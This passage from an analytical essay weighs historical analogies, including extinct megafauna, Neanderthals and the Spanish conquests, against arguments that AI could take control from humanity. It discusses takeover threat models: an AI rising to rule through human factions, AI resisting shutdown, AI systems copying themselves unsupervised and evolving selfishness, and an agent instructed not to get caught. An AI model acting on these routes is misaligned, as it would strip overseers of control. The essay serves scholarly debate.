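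One objection was that archaeologists had found few signs that people in southern South America hunted the extinct animals much. Popular Archaeology's *Extinct South American megafauna were a staple in the diet* reports a test of this by Luciano Prates and colleagues, who examined animal bones from 20 early sites in Argentina, Chile and Uruguay. Extinct large mammals, including giant sloths, giant armadillos and horses, dominated the bones at 15 of the sites. People began to eat smaller animals such as the guanaco, a wild relative of the llama, only after the large ones had mostly disappeared, about 11,600 years ago.

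Big, dense bones last longer than small ones, as Brain found with goat bones, and this may inflate the share of large animals at these sites. Evidence that people ate a species also doesn't prove that they hunted it to extinction. But the study does remove the objection that hunters in the region mostly left these animals alone. Climate probably contributed to the extinctions, though researchers still argue about how much, especially in North America.

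Hunters did not have to kill many large mammals each year to wipe them out, because these animals breed slowly. Suppose a population of 10,000 giant sloths can replace at most 3% of its members each year, and hunters kill 4%. The population then shrinks by 1% a year, too slowly for anyone to notice in a lifetime, and the last sloth dies after about 900 years. The hunters wanted meat, so losing the sloths was against their interests.

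These extinctions are strong evidence that a more capable species can destroy others without meaning to. They support the third premise of the gorilla argument, but are otherwise a poor comparison for AI. An AI would not want people for food, and sloths could not see what was happening, discuss it, or redesign the hunters, as people might with an AI.

### The disappearance of the Neanderthals

Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia for several hundred thousand years and disappeared about 40,000 years ago. They are an appealing comparison because they were so much like us. In William Golding's novel *The Inheritors* (1955), modern humans destroy a gentle band of Neanderthals, and for much of the twentieth century many people assumed that something similar had happened. The argument about AI is that modern humans eliminated Neanderthals because we were slightly more capable, and that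 AI will eliminate us because it will be more capable than we are by a wider margin.

In 2010 a team led by Svante Pääbo published a draft of the Neanderthal genome and found that people outside Africa have inherited some Neanderthal DNA. It makes up about 2% of their genomes today. Two groups dated the interbreeding in 2024. Leonardo Iasi and colleagues compared 59 ancient genomes with those of living people and concluded that most of it took place between about 50,500 and 43,500 years ago. Arev Sümer and colleagues used the oldest modern human genomes from Europe and arrived at 49,000 to 45,000 years ago. The two groups also interbred more than once. A man who lived in Romania about 40,000 years ago had a Neanderthal ancestor only four to six generations back, though his line seems to have left no living descendants.

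Neanderthals were also very few. In 2024 Liming Li and colleagues lowered the estimate of their breeding population from about 3,400 to 2,400, after accounting for human DNA that had entered it much earlier. A Neanderthal woman from the Altai mountains in Siberia had parents as closely related as half-siblings. A Neanderthal nicknamed Thorin came from a group in southern France that had apparently exchanged no genes with other Neanderthals for some 50,000 years, though some lived only a couple of weeks' walk away.

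Modellers have tested whether Neanderthals could have died out without superior rivals. In 2019, Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated Neanderthal populations of between 50 and 5,000 individuals, with no modern humans present. Inbreeding alone wiped out only the smallest populations. When the researchers added the difficulty of finding mates in a sparse population and random variation in births and deaths, even the larger ones could die out within 10,000 years. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman had shown in 2017 that steady, low-level migration from Africa could lead modern humans to replace Neanderthals even if neither group had any advantage, because only the modern humans kept receiving newcomers. In 2025, Andrea Amadei and colleagues calculated that repeated small immigrations, with interbreeding, could have diluted the Neanderthals' genes almost to nothing in 10,000 to 30,000 years.

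Not every model gives the same result. Axel Timmermann's 2020 simulation, which included the climate, reproduced the actual timing of the Neanderthals' extinction only when modern humans were much better at exploiting the same food. These models show which causes could have been sufficient, and several could have been. The best-known possible case of a modern human killing a Neanderthal is a man from Shanidar Cave in Iraq with a cut in one rib. A light thrown spear, a weapon usually associated with modern humans, could have made the cut, but a single injury is weak evidence of extermination.

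The Neanderthal argument fails the dependence test. Its second step must now be roughly that a small, scattered population disappeared after a larger one arrived, partly by merging with it, and that the newcomers may or may not have been more capable. We can't infer from this what a more capable party will do to eight billion people, who don't share the Neanderthals' main weakness, their small population.

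Still, the new account is only partly reassuring. Neanderthals have some living descendants because they interbred with modern humans, but people and computers cannot have children. In the migration model, a group can also lose its place to newcomers who are not superior, as long as they keep arriving. Anyone who can pay for the computers can run more copies of an AI system, so the number of copies may deserve as much attention as the system's intelligence.

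### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

The Spanish conquests attract writers on AI because the conquerors started with so little. The fullest comparison is AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (2020), an essay by Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*. He was answering colleagues who believed that an AI could take over only if it had more power than the rest of the world combined. He gives three counterexamples:

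- Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he held Tenochtitlan, the capital of an empire of several million people.
- Francisco Pizarro entered the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, invited the emperor to a meeting and took him hostage.
- Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with about a thousand Portuguese soldiers, seized ports around the Indian Ocean from states that in several battles had more cannon than he did.

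Kokotajlo infers that a small force can occasionally conquer a large region despite having a tiny share of the world's resources, only a modest lead in technology and cunning, little knowledge of the region, and internal quarrels. He concludes that a takeover by an AI with a similar edge would be less implausible than people sometimes think, though he adds that the cases prove nothing about AI.

Kokotajlo doubts that weapons alone explain the European conquests. He thinks that if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors to use his equipment and then left, they would not have conquered Mexico. He credits experience as well. The Portuguese had been seizing African ports for a century, and Pizarro could learn from Cortés.

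Later popular versions are bolder. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay written with extensive help from AI, adds the Normans, the European partition of Africa, the Bolsheviks and many others to the same three stories. It argues that modest advantages were enough for Cortés to conquer the Aztecs, and that a superintelligent AI would have far larger ones.

### How historians have revised the conquest

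In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), the historian Matthew Restall disputes the story that a few brilliant Europeans overthrew an empire by themselves. He argues that Cortés followed routines Spaniards had already developed in the Caribbean, where they found interpreters, recruited allies and seized the local ruler. This supports what Kokotajlo wrote about experience. But Restall also objects to the "myth of the white conquistador", because most of the people who fought on the Spanish side were Indigenous, and some were African.

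By Kokotajlo's own figures, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside 80,000 to 200,000 Indigenous allies at the siege of Tenochtitlan in 1521, so Spaniards were at most about one in eighty of the attackers. Many of the allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that had been fighting the Aztecs for decades. The Tlaxcalans saw the war as largely their own and the Spaniards as useful foreign help in winning it.

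The conquest also took much longer than two years. Restall considers the belief that it was soon complete another myth, since Spanish control remained patchy for generations. A commenter on *Predictions/questions about conquistadors*, Kokotajlo's follow-up to his essay, recommends Restall and points out that the Aztec and Inca empires were fairly new and very unpopular. The Maya, who had no single empire to capture, held out longer, and their last independent kingdom fell in 1697.

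The conquistadors had a good many failures, though Kokotajlo said they had few when he denied picking only successes. The governor of Cuba sent Pánfilo de Narváez to arrest Cortés in 1520, and Cortés defeated him. In 1528 Narváez led about 300 men into Florida, and only four of them are known to have reached Mexico. The Mapuche of southern Chile killed the Spanish governor in 1553 and stayed independent for another three centuries. Albuquerque did not complete his plan either, because he failed to take Aden, which guarded the route to the Red Sea, and spices went on reaching Europe that way. J. C. Sharman argues in *Empires of the Weak* (2019) that the Portuguese held their ports partly because the great Asian land powers cared little about the sea. These failures are consistent with the claim that small forces sometimes win, but they suggest that such victories are much rarer than Kokotajlo's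 three examples imply.

### The dispute over disease

Old World diseases killed a huge part of the Indigenous population, and many accounts treat them as the main cause of the conquest. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires*, from a history textbook, gives smallpox as much weight as military resources and strategy in the fall of Tenochtitlan. Soon after the essay appeared, Matthew Barnett objected to Kokotajlo that if disease was the main cause, the lesson is about pandemics and has little to do with small advantages in technology or cunning.

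Kokotajlo replied that disease played no part in Albuquerque's victories, and that even after losing 90% of their people, the Aztecs and Incas would still have outnumbered the Spaniards many times over. He assumed that a society keeps about a tenth of its power after such a loss. Barnett thought it would keep far less, because the survivors can no longer coordinate when so many leaders, farmers and soldiers have died.

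Barnett is surely right about the effect of such a loss, but the 90% figure mostly describes a decline over about a century and several epidemics. By the siege of 1521, central Mexico had been through only the first of these epidemics. Smallpox had arrived the year before, apparently with the expedition sent to arrest Cortés, and it killed Tlaxcalans as well as Aztecs. It also killed the new Aztec emperor, who had ruled for less than three months. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the Inca emperor before Pizarro's invasion and set off the civil war that Pizarro exploited. Disease therefore helped the invaders early on by disrupting governments, and later by leaving too few people to resist settlement.

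In the follow-up, Kokotajlo recorded predictions, with probabilities, before reading a long nineteenth-century history of both conquests. He gave an 80% chance that he would conclude Cortés could have won without the disease at least one time in ten, and he did. He had expected guns to matter little, and after reading he ranked horses first in importance, then steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He had not expected the small fleet the Spaniards built on the lake around Tenochtitlan to be so important, or Aztec intelligence about the invaders to be so good.

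The test's weakness is that he marked his own answers against one old book. That book drew heavily on Spanish testimony, including Cortés's letters to his king justifying an illegal expedition. Kokotajlo credits Cortés with ruling Mexico through a captive emperor for months before smallpox came. Restall argued in 2018 that Cortés largely invented this early captivity, and that Moctezuma remained in charge for most of that time.

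### Control through alliances

An argument of the form "the Spaniards had better technology, so they won, and AI will have better technology still" loses its first premise. Better technology helped, but it did not win without local armies, and in Florida and Chile it was not enough. Kokotajlo's version survives the dependence test because it already relied partly on diplomacy. With the history updated, it becomes:

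1. A small party can gain control of a much larger society if that society is divided and some of its factions want the newcomer's help.
2. Modern societies are divided, and their factions will want help from AI.
3. An AI with aims of its own could end up on top of its human allies, as the Spaniards did.

So an AI could take over without first becoming stronger than everyone else put together. Kokotajlo imagines a conflict in which people with AI advisers defeat ordinary people. Along the way, the advisers become the real rulers, with obedient humans to put down the others. The East India Company is probably better evidence for the first premise than Cortés is, since it came to govern much of India with a mostly Indian army.

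The third premise is the hardest to defend. Kokotajlo asks why no local ruler played the quarrelling Spaniards against one another and came out on top. He attributes the result partly to cunning but mostly to other factors, which he does not settle. The later history suggests two of them. Ships kept bringing more Spaniards, and epidemics kept reducing the number of their allies. Additional copies of an AI could reinforce it as new arrivals reinforced the Spaniards, but the comparison does not show that the copies would share an aim or that their human allies would fail to notice.

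Division within a society can help or hinder an invader. Resentful subjects helped Cortés defeat the Aztecs, but a strict hierarchy helped Pizarro defeat the Inca, because whoever held the emperor could give orders to everyone below him. The Maya had many small governments, so an invader could find plenty of allies but could not take control by capturing one ruler. A society worried about this kind of takeover would therefore want few bitter internal enemies and few offices or computer systems from which one party could direct everything else.

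### Barnett's case against analogies

Barnett widened his objection in 2024, after collecting comparisons of AI to aliens, octopuses, chimpanzees, nuclear weapons, engineered viruses and the sorcerer's apprentice. He complained that people regularly mistake such comparisons for arguments, and that speakers often intend them as arguments. In his view, they give listeners a detailed but false picture, even when the speaker only wanted to explain an idea.

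Barnett also thinks people choose these analogies for their mood. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, once passed on a comparison between training an AI and raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small and tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why the animal should not be a golden retriever. People raise both chimpanzees and dogs, and he sees no reason to prefer the chimpanzee except that it frightens people. One could answer that golden retrievers come from thousands of years of breeding for tameness, and that nobody has had that long with AI. But Barnett's point is that this argument is about how well developers can select for good behaviour, and it needs neither animal.

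Barnett expects AIs to develop within human society, trained on human writing and shaped, inspected and selected by people for roles they need filled. Gorillas had no such influence over humans, nor did the Aztecs over the Spanish. One commenter answered that Barnett's "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends is also reasoning by analogy, only less openly, because it assumes that the future will resemble the recent past. That objection is fair, although researchers can at least check whether a trend is continuing.

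Defenders of analogies can also reply that they mean to establish possibility, not probability. Barnett grants that the chimpanzee analogy shows misalignment is logically possible, and objects only when it is used in place of a model of how likely misalignment is. A single real case is enough to refute the claim that something can't happen. Cortés's conquest refutes the claim that a small group can never gain control of a large society, and the moa's extinction refutes the claim that no species destroys another without intending to. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* shows the limit of this method. A list of successful takeovers leaves out the failed ones, so however long it is, it can't show how often such attempts succeed.

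The difference matters because the arguments have several steps. If analogies persuaded someone that each of Ngo's four premises was 80% likely, given the ones before it, the conclusion would be about 41% likely (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 50% each, it would be about 6% likely. Choosing between such figures requires evidence about AI systems and the people who build them.

Ngo separates how likely the second-species argument is to be correct from how seriously people should take it. He borrows an example from Russell: if a message from space announced that aliens would land within the next century, people should prepare, even if they doubted the message and didn't know whether the aliens were hostile. But he warns against using this to argue that AI safety should remain a major priority even if the chance of catastrophe were far below 1%. If the chance were that low, he writes, the field's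 concepts and arguments would probably contain basic confusions, and researchers should clear those up first.

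## Whether intelligence brings a wish to dominate

Cortés's conquest of Mexico and the hunting of gorillas may suggest what a more capable party can do to a weaker one. But Cortés wanted Mexico and the hunters wanted meat, which doesn't explain why a machine would want to do the same. Some well-known forecasts filled this gap by assuming that more intelligent beings seek to rule less intelligent ones.

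### Warwick and Hawking

Kevin Warwick, then professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, published his book *March of the Machines* in March 1997. The next day, Warwick (1997), in *Come in humans, your time is up*, gave readers of a British newspaper for academics a short version of his case:

1. People dominate other animals because they are more intelligent. Many animals are stronger or faster.
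2. Machines will become as intelligent as people, and then far more so.
3. Whatever is most intelligent dominates everything else. (Warwick assumes this without stating it.)

He concluded that people should prepare for "a life of slavery", with human farms and perhaps human pets.

The third premise generalises from a single species and equates the ability to rule with the wish to rule. Warwick did not explain why the machines would want slaves. Butler's machines needed people to feed and repair them, but machines that did everything better than people would have little use for human labour.

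One of Warwick's examples counts against his premise. He wrote that if a human appeared with a thousand times the normal brain power, the rest of us could probably get rid of this person by dropping them into the Thames one night. So intelligence does not guarantee power. Warwick thought machines would be different because people would depend on them. A country that switched off its automated defences would be exposed to attack, and he considered the Internet already too big to turn off. This argument is much stronger, and it doesn't require the machines to want anything.

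Elsewhere he came closer to giving machines a motive. The Independent reported his view that an intelligent machine could have a "killer instinct" like the robot assassin's in the *Terminator* films. In a later book, according to Times Higher Education's *Slaves of the machines*, he called intelligence the sword by which people had lived and predicted that they would die by it "in the hands of robots". But he was still inferring what machines will do from what people have done to animals.

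The physicist Stephen Hawking made a milder claim in December 2014. The BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* quotes his prediction that a full AI would redesign itself at an ever increasing rate, and that humans, "limited by slow biological evolution, couldn't compete, and would be superseded". He did not mention a wish to dominate or say what people and machines would compete for.

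Hawking also told the Financial Times that computers might "take over", in comments reproduced in the Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*. He said genetic engineers would wait about 18 years to see any benefit from improving human DNA, while computers doubled their speed and memory every 18 months. At that rate, computers would double their speed and memory twelve times, a roughly 4,000-fold increase, before the first improved children grew up. Speed and memory are not ambition, but machines can supersede people without ambition, as electronic computers did when they replaced the clerks who used to do calculations for a living.

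### Intelligence as a title to rule

Warwick may have left his third premise unstated because it sounded like common sense. In *Intelligence* (2017), an essay for the magazine Aeon, the philosopher Stephen Cave traces how it came to sound that way, starting with Plato, who proposed that philosophers should be kings. Plato's pupil Aristotle used the idea to defend the existing order, arguing that educated men naturally ruled over women, manual workers and animals. European colonisers later argued that less intelligent peoples were unfit to govern their own lands. In the nineteenth century Francis Galton, a cousin of Darwin, wanted to identify the most able people and encourage them to breed. Officials in California eventually had some 20,000 people sterilised.

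The idea fell out of favour for most of the two thousand years after Aristotle. Cave (2020), in *The Problem with Intelligence*, notes that Christians in this period valued piety above cleverness, and kings claimed their thrones by divine right or inheritance. Intellectual rank became important again in the seventeenth century, when republicans wanted an alternative to hereditary rule and colonisers wanted a justification for conquest. Intelligence tests later expressed this rank in numbers. American psychologists tested 1.75 million army recruits during the First World War, and one of them, Carl Brigham, used the results to rank races, in an analysis he later admitted was baseless.

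Cave argues that people who believe the most intelligent belong at the top will naturally expect more intelligent robots to send them to the bottom. He thinks this helps explain researcher Kate Crawford's observation that the loudest warnings about superintelligence in 2016 came from affluent white men. They had the most to lose if something more intelligent came along. The explanation is plausible for some prominent people but hard to extend to the public. Pew Research Center surveys have found that American women are more concerned than men about AI in daily life, though that question covers much more than a takeover.

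Cave's history also concerns a different claim from Warwick's. Aristotle argued that intelligent people *ought* to rule, which does not imply that intelligence makes anyone *want* to. The colonisers already wanted land and labour, and cited their supposed intelligence to justify taking them. The history can explain why Warwick's premise felt obvious, but it can't show that intelligent machines would be harmless.

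### The critics' argument

Arthur C. Clarke complained in 1962 that people who feared hostile machines were projecting their own instincts. Several scientists have since developed this complaint into an argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is a means of reaching goals. It does not supply the goals.
2. The human wish to dominate comes from natural selection. Among our primate ancestors, high rank brought food and mates, so those who sought it tended to leave more descendants.
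3. AI systems have not been through this selection.
4. They will therefore have no wish to dominate, unless someone gives them one.
5. Without such a wish, they will not take over.

The psychologist Steven Pinker relies mainly on the first premise. Edge's *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes his complaint that stories of AI catastrophe "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". He asks why superhuman robots would want to depose their masters, since being smart is not the same as wanting something.

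In *The Iron Law of Intelligence* (2015), John Tooby, a founder of evolutionary psychology, traced animals' wants to natural selection. Brains evolved to control action, he argued, and selection kept a mental program only if the resulting behaviour produced descendants. Animals are therefore motivated intelligences that can act on the world. AI systems in 2015 had at most trivial motives and could take only a few kinds of action, such as running a refinery. Tooby thought people were projecting "primate dominance dramas" onto them. But he also wrote that engineers could turn AI into a motivated intelligence able to act, and that this would be insane. AI companies now sell agents that pursue assigned tasks for hours and act through their users' accounts, so Tooby's description of AI is out of date and his warning may now apply.

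In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun made the fullest case that intelligence does not create a drive to dominate. They compare it to horns or claws, which are also tools for survival. Their best evidence is that female Asian elephants live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate with receptive females. Since both sexes belong to the same species, a difference in intelligence is unlikely to explain this. Female African savannah elephants do form hierarchies, usually with the oldest at the top, which also suggests that dominance depends on how animals live rather than how intelligent they are.

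Zador and LeCun add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. In 2017, Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compared Swedish politicians' scores on military aptitude tests with those of the population. They found that the politicians scored above average, though not at the very top, which qualifies Zador and LeCun's claim. Ability may help people win office, but the finding isn't evidence that ability makes people want office.

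The first premise is therefore sound, and it is enough to refute Warwick's third. The fourth step is less secure, because natural selection may not be the only way to produce a trait that evolved in animals. Flight evolved in birds, for example, but engineers also built aeroplanes. Finding out whether AI systems will seek control requires looking at how developers make them.

### Drexler on what training selects

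Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, did this in a November 2025 essay, which he revised in January 2026 under the title *The Resource Frame*. He accepts that AI systems go through selection, but asks what they are selected for.

Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, so self-preservation underlies everything else they do. AI developers adjust a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce its errors on training tasks. They also choose designs, training methods and data according to how useful the resulting systems are. Nothing in this process directly rewards a system for continuing to exist. A model can run when someone needs it, stop, and run again elsewhere. Drexler compares the process to breeding domestic animals, as Butler in effect did in 1863. People bred dogs and dairy cattle for the traits they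 wanted, which often left the animals less able to survive in the wild.

Drexler concludes that AI systems do not develop drives like those of organisms by default. He is more careful about exceptions than Zador and LeCun. Developers could deliberately build a system that pursues its own survival, some kinds of training might produce one, and models that learn from human writing can imitate people who want power. He considers such tendencies easier to correct than a drive the whole system depends on.

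He also expects selection for usefulness to create its own dangers. Social media companies selected algorithms to hold people's attention, and the algorithms did so while encouraging addiction and polarisation. More capable systems might become so good at giving people what they appear to want that people lose their judgement and ability to act for themselves.

Drexler proposes keeping capable AI under control by dividing large tasks as organisations already do. Some systems would draft plans, people would choose among the plans, and other systems would carry out limited tasks or monitor the results. He argues that his critics must show that every sufficiently capable AI will become dangerous, while he need only show that some designs will not. This is a good reply to anyone who considers disaster inevitable, but it doesn't answer the more modest warning that someone could cause a disaster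 by building a single dangerous system with enough reach. His proposal also depends on people continuing to choose the plans, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that companies under competitive pressure would gradually remove them from that role.

### Yudkowsky's warnings against anthropomorphism

Some of the people who did most to spread fears of AI takeover had made the critics' point years earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, devoted a long part of *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) to the mistake of reading human drives into machines. In his main example, a human who is punched on the nose feels an immediate urge to hit back, but a young AI might conclude only that it should stand somewhere else next time. To come up with the idea of retaliating on its own, the AI would have to work out that the blow was deliberate, that people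 tend to avoid hitting those who hit back, and that hitting back would serve its own goals. Humans can skip this reasoning because evolution gave them the reflex.

Yudkowsky argued that selfishness works the same way. Natural selection acted mainly on individuals, so it built minds whose goals centre on themselves. An AI without such goals would have no selfishness to suppress. He dismissed the resentful robot rebellion of early science fiction as silly and thought Hollywood had taught people to worry about the wrong things.

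Yudkowsky returned to the subject in a 2008 chapter on AI and global risk. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, quotes the chapter's example of old science-fiction magazine covers showing a monstrous alien carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists had apparently not asked why a giant insect would find a woman attractive. Bostrom adds that an AI could be even less like us than the alien, which would at least have evolved and might therefore care about food, injury or its young. He makes an exception for a digital copy of a human brain, which might inherit human motives.

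### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom developed the separation of intelligence from goals into the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. The name comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two orthogonal, or perpendicular, axes without moving along the other. The thesis has minor exceptions. For instance, a very simple system could not hold a complicated goal, and a mind that strongly wanted to be unintelligent might not stay intelligent for long.

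The most common objection is that a sufficiently intelligent being would discover what is morally right and therefore do it. Bostrom replies with the view of the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire might outweigh whatever motivation a moral belief supplies. Bostrom also borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over a slight ache on a Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning how to satisfy it.

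Pinker's remark that being smart is not the same as wanting something is close to a summary of the thesis. Yet Pinker uses the idea to calm people, and Bostrom uses it to alarm them. Both uses are possible because, under the thesis, we can't assume that a superintelligent machine will be hostile or power-hungry, or that it will be wise, kind or content with little. In a point-by-point reply to Yudkowsky, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice", but found the rest of Yudkowsky's statement of the thesis too full of jargon to judge.

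Bostrom's standard example of a harmless-looking goal is calculating the decimals of pi. A machine with that goal would have no ill will toward anyone, but it would have no reason to spare resources people need if it could use those resources to build more computers.

The orthogonality thesis is only about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are, so neither side can base a forecast on it alone. Bostrom separately predicted that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with human-like values. Language models have made this less obvious, because their developers begin by training them to imitate human writing. How closely their values resemble ours depends on the models themselves and can't be settled by any general fact about intelligence.

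### Losing control to a machine without ambition

LeCun later defended the critics' fifth step, writing that politicians and business leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, but the leader still makes the decisions and most of the staff don't want the leader's job. He expects people to design AI to be like such staff.

The comparison shows that a less intelligent party can remain in charge of a more intelligent one. But a leader can lose control even to staff who have no ambition. A minister who can't follow the figures may sign whatever the department recommends, and after some years nobody else there may know how to do things differently, though the minister is still formally in charge. Elections, courts and journalists limit how far this can go in a ministry, and officials also have an interest in governing well because they live in the country they run. An AI system would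 not share that interest unless its developers had managed to instill it.

Yudkowsky's 2001 book contains a case of harm without hostility. He imagined a traffic-control system that begins running over pedestrians to keep the cars moving. It has no grudge against pedestrians. Its designers gave it the goal of moving traffic, and nothing in that goal counts the deaths against the plan. In a real city, someone would presumably switch it off. For people to lose control, three things must be true:

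- The system's goal conflicts with what people want in some important situation.
- The system has enough ability and authority to act on its goal.
- People cannot correct it in time, because they don't notice, because they can no longer manage without it, or because it prevents them.

A system could resist being shut down because it loves power, but it could also do so to complete an ordinary task like HAL's mission. Bostrom and others argue that power is useful for almost any goal.

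Zador and LeCun come close to this problem when they write that AI can serve "whatever goals we set for it". They mention Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or let one come to harm by doing nothing. Asimov's stories are largely about how such laws go wrong. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that manage the world economy conclude that people will come to harm if they run their own affairs. To obey the First Law, the machines quietly take control and push their opponents out of positions of influence. The story shows that a takeover without any wish to dominate is conceivable, though it is not evidence about real machines.

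LeCun's answer is to build systems that can act only to satisfy objectives set by their designers, including safety rules. If engineers can make this work, people would stay in control. The case for this approach then depends on how well engineers can specify and test the objectives, not on the history of primates.

So the critics have refuted the inference from intelligence to ambition, and with it the predictions of Warwick's slave farms and of machines with a killer instinct. Their objection doesn't affect Russell's argument that people will specify goals badly, or the argument of Kulveit and colleagues that people will hand over decisions one by one, because neither depends on machines having ambition. The critics also don't deny that ambitious people could use AI. Tooby thought the foreseeable danger came from humans bent on dominance with ever better tools, and Zador and LeCun imagine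 a third world war fought by robots under human command.

AI systems may not have escaped natural selection. People copy the systems that succeed and abandon the others, and developers may not control everything that this process favours. If AI systems are under natural selection, they could become selfish and develop a drive to dominate, according to *The Selfish Machine*.

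## Natural selection among AI systems

Natural selection can occur without DNA or even living things. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin reduced it to three conditions: variation, heredity and differential fitness, meaning that some variants leave more successors than others. Any population that meets all three will evolve by natural selection.

These conditions do not imply that the survivors are better in any general sense. Boudry and the philosopher Simon Friederich note in *The Selfish Machine* that many early predictions about machines assumed otherwise, treating evolution as a climb towards ever greater intelligence with machines as the next step up. Biologists have abandoned that picture but still use Lewontin's conditions, so an argument that starts from those conditions relies on current evolutionary theory.

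### Hendrycks's argument

The best-known argument of this kind comes from Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. He reasons from Lewontin's conditions to a loss of human control:

1. Companies, armies and individuals want different things from AI, so many different systems will exist.
2. Developers make new systems by copying, adjusting or imitating old ones. Even when they train a model from scratch, they reuse designs and data that worked before.
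3. Some systems spread further than others, because more people buy them or more rivals imitate them.
4. Natural selection therefore acts on AI systems.
5. Natural selection usually favours selfish behaviour. Altruism evolves mainly among relatives, or between parties that can repay each other, and neither condition is likely to protect people from AIs that no longer need them.
6. Careful developers could select against selfish systems, but they would lose ground to careless ones.
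7. The most influential AI systems will therefore be selfish. If they are also more intelligent than people, people may lose control of the future.

Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught. The two agents may behave identically for months. Then a low-risk opportunity to make money illegally comes up, and only the second agent takes it. Other companies see the profits and copy the second agent, though none of them set out to build an agent that breaks the law.

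Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own kind at the expense of others, whether or not it is intended. Male lions often kill cubs fathered by rivals, which makes the mothers ready to mate again sooner, and the habit can spread without the lions understanding this. But Hendrycks uses the word very broadly when he writes that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly. By that standard, the electronic computers that replaced human clerks were selfish too. Someone could accept the seventh step in this weak sense and still expect every AI system to switch off when told.

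Bostrom had worried about a similar process in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined a population of digital minds that could copy themselves, and asked whether evolution would preserve what people value, such as play, art and consciousness. If these took effort and brought no advantage, minds that gave them up would eventually outnumber the rest. His remedy was a "singleton", one authority strong enough to stop the competition. Hendrycks's optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, also has no real competition, because one trustworthy company dominates the market.

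The 2023 Scientific American opinion article *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* applies the reasoning to countries. It describes two states run by AI, where people no longer contribute to the economy. One state devotes itself to its citizens' pleasure, while the other spends less on them and more on resources and technology, so it grows stronger and might take over the first. The example assumes that strong states absorb weak ones, but many small rich countries have stayed independent for generations. The article also offers bacteria as a more hopeful precedent, since they survived the arrival of animals and many now live inside them.

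### Who does the selecting

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions. They deny that selfishness follows. Their reply starts from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's view that populations can be more or less Darwinian. Bacteria that evolve resistance to a drug are a clear case. Most computer viruses are a marginal one, because they multiply but do not mutate. AI development differs from the clear cases in several ways:

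| | Typical evolution in nature | AI development |
|---|---|---|
| New variants | Small, random changes | Deliberate changes, some of them very large |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| What decides success | Surviving and breeding | What people choose to build, approve and buy |
| Foresight | None | Engineers can partly predict the results |

Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is whether selection is blind or directed. Breeders have directed the evolution of dogs, and owners have often killed or refused to breed dogs that attacked people. Dogs vary, inherit traits and differ in how many puppies they have, so they meet Lewontin's conditions, yet many breeds are meek and obedient. Boudry and Friederich therefore accuse Hendrycks of changing definitions, using the broad one to establish that natural selection applies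 to AI and then drawing a conclusion that holds only for blind selection.

This criticism is correct, and it changes the fifth step. Selection favours whatever gets a system copied, so whether it favours selfishness depends on who controls the copying. Drexler makes the same point when he compares AI training to breeding. But domestication does not guarantee safety, since people have bred dogs to fight and an army could breed AI systems to kill.

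Boudry and Friederich also dispute the sixth step, that competition puts careful companies at a disadvantage. Airlines compete fiercely, but flying has become much safer, partly because passengers avoid airlines they don't trust. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed the airline's poor security and contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear power has also become safer, and regulators and courts in both industries have penalized careless companies.

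A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, though, while an AI agent may mostly harm people who never bought it. Market pressure for safety would then be weaker, and more would depend on the law. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI can fail in far more ways than a reactor and that engineers don't understand its inner workings nearly as well. They reply that breeders managed for thousands of years without understanding genetics, but those breeders also sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accident.

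Boudry and Friederich's reassurance has one explicit condition, that people stay in control of how AI systems reproduce. If the systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money, they would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed in the wild. Both authors agree with Hendrycks that such systems could evolve a drive to dominate and resist being switched off.

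In *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a scientist recalls a meeting with the AI pioneers Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy and the biologist Joshua Lederberg, who argued that computers would evolve to succeed humans. The scientist answers that this cannot happen unless computers learn to replicate "completely without human intervention". That requirement is too strict. A flu virus relies on the cells it infects to replicate, and an AI system could likewise spread through people who copied it willingly, as long as nobody was in a position to stop them all.

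### A market that bred bad calculators

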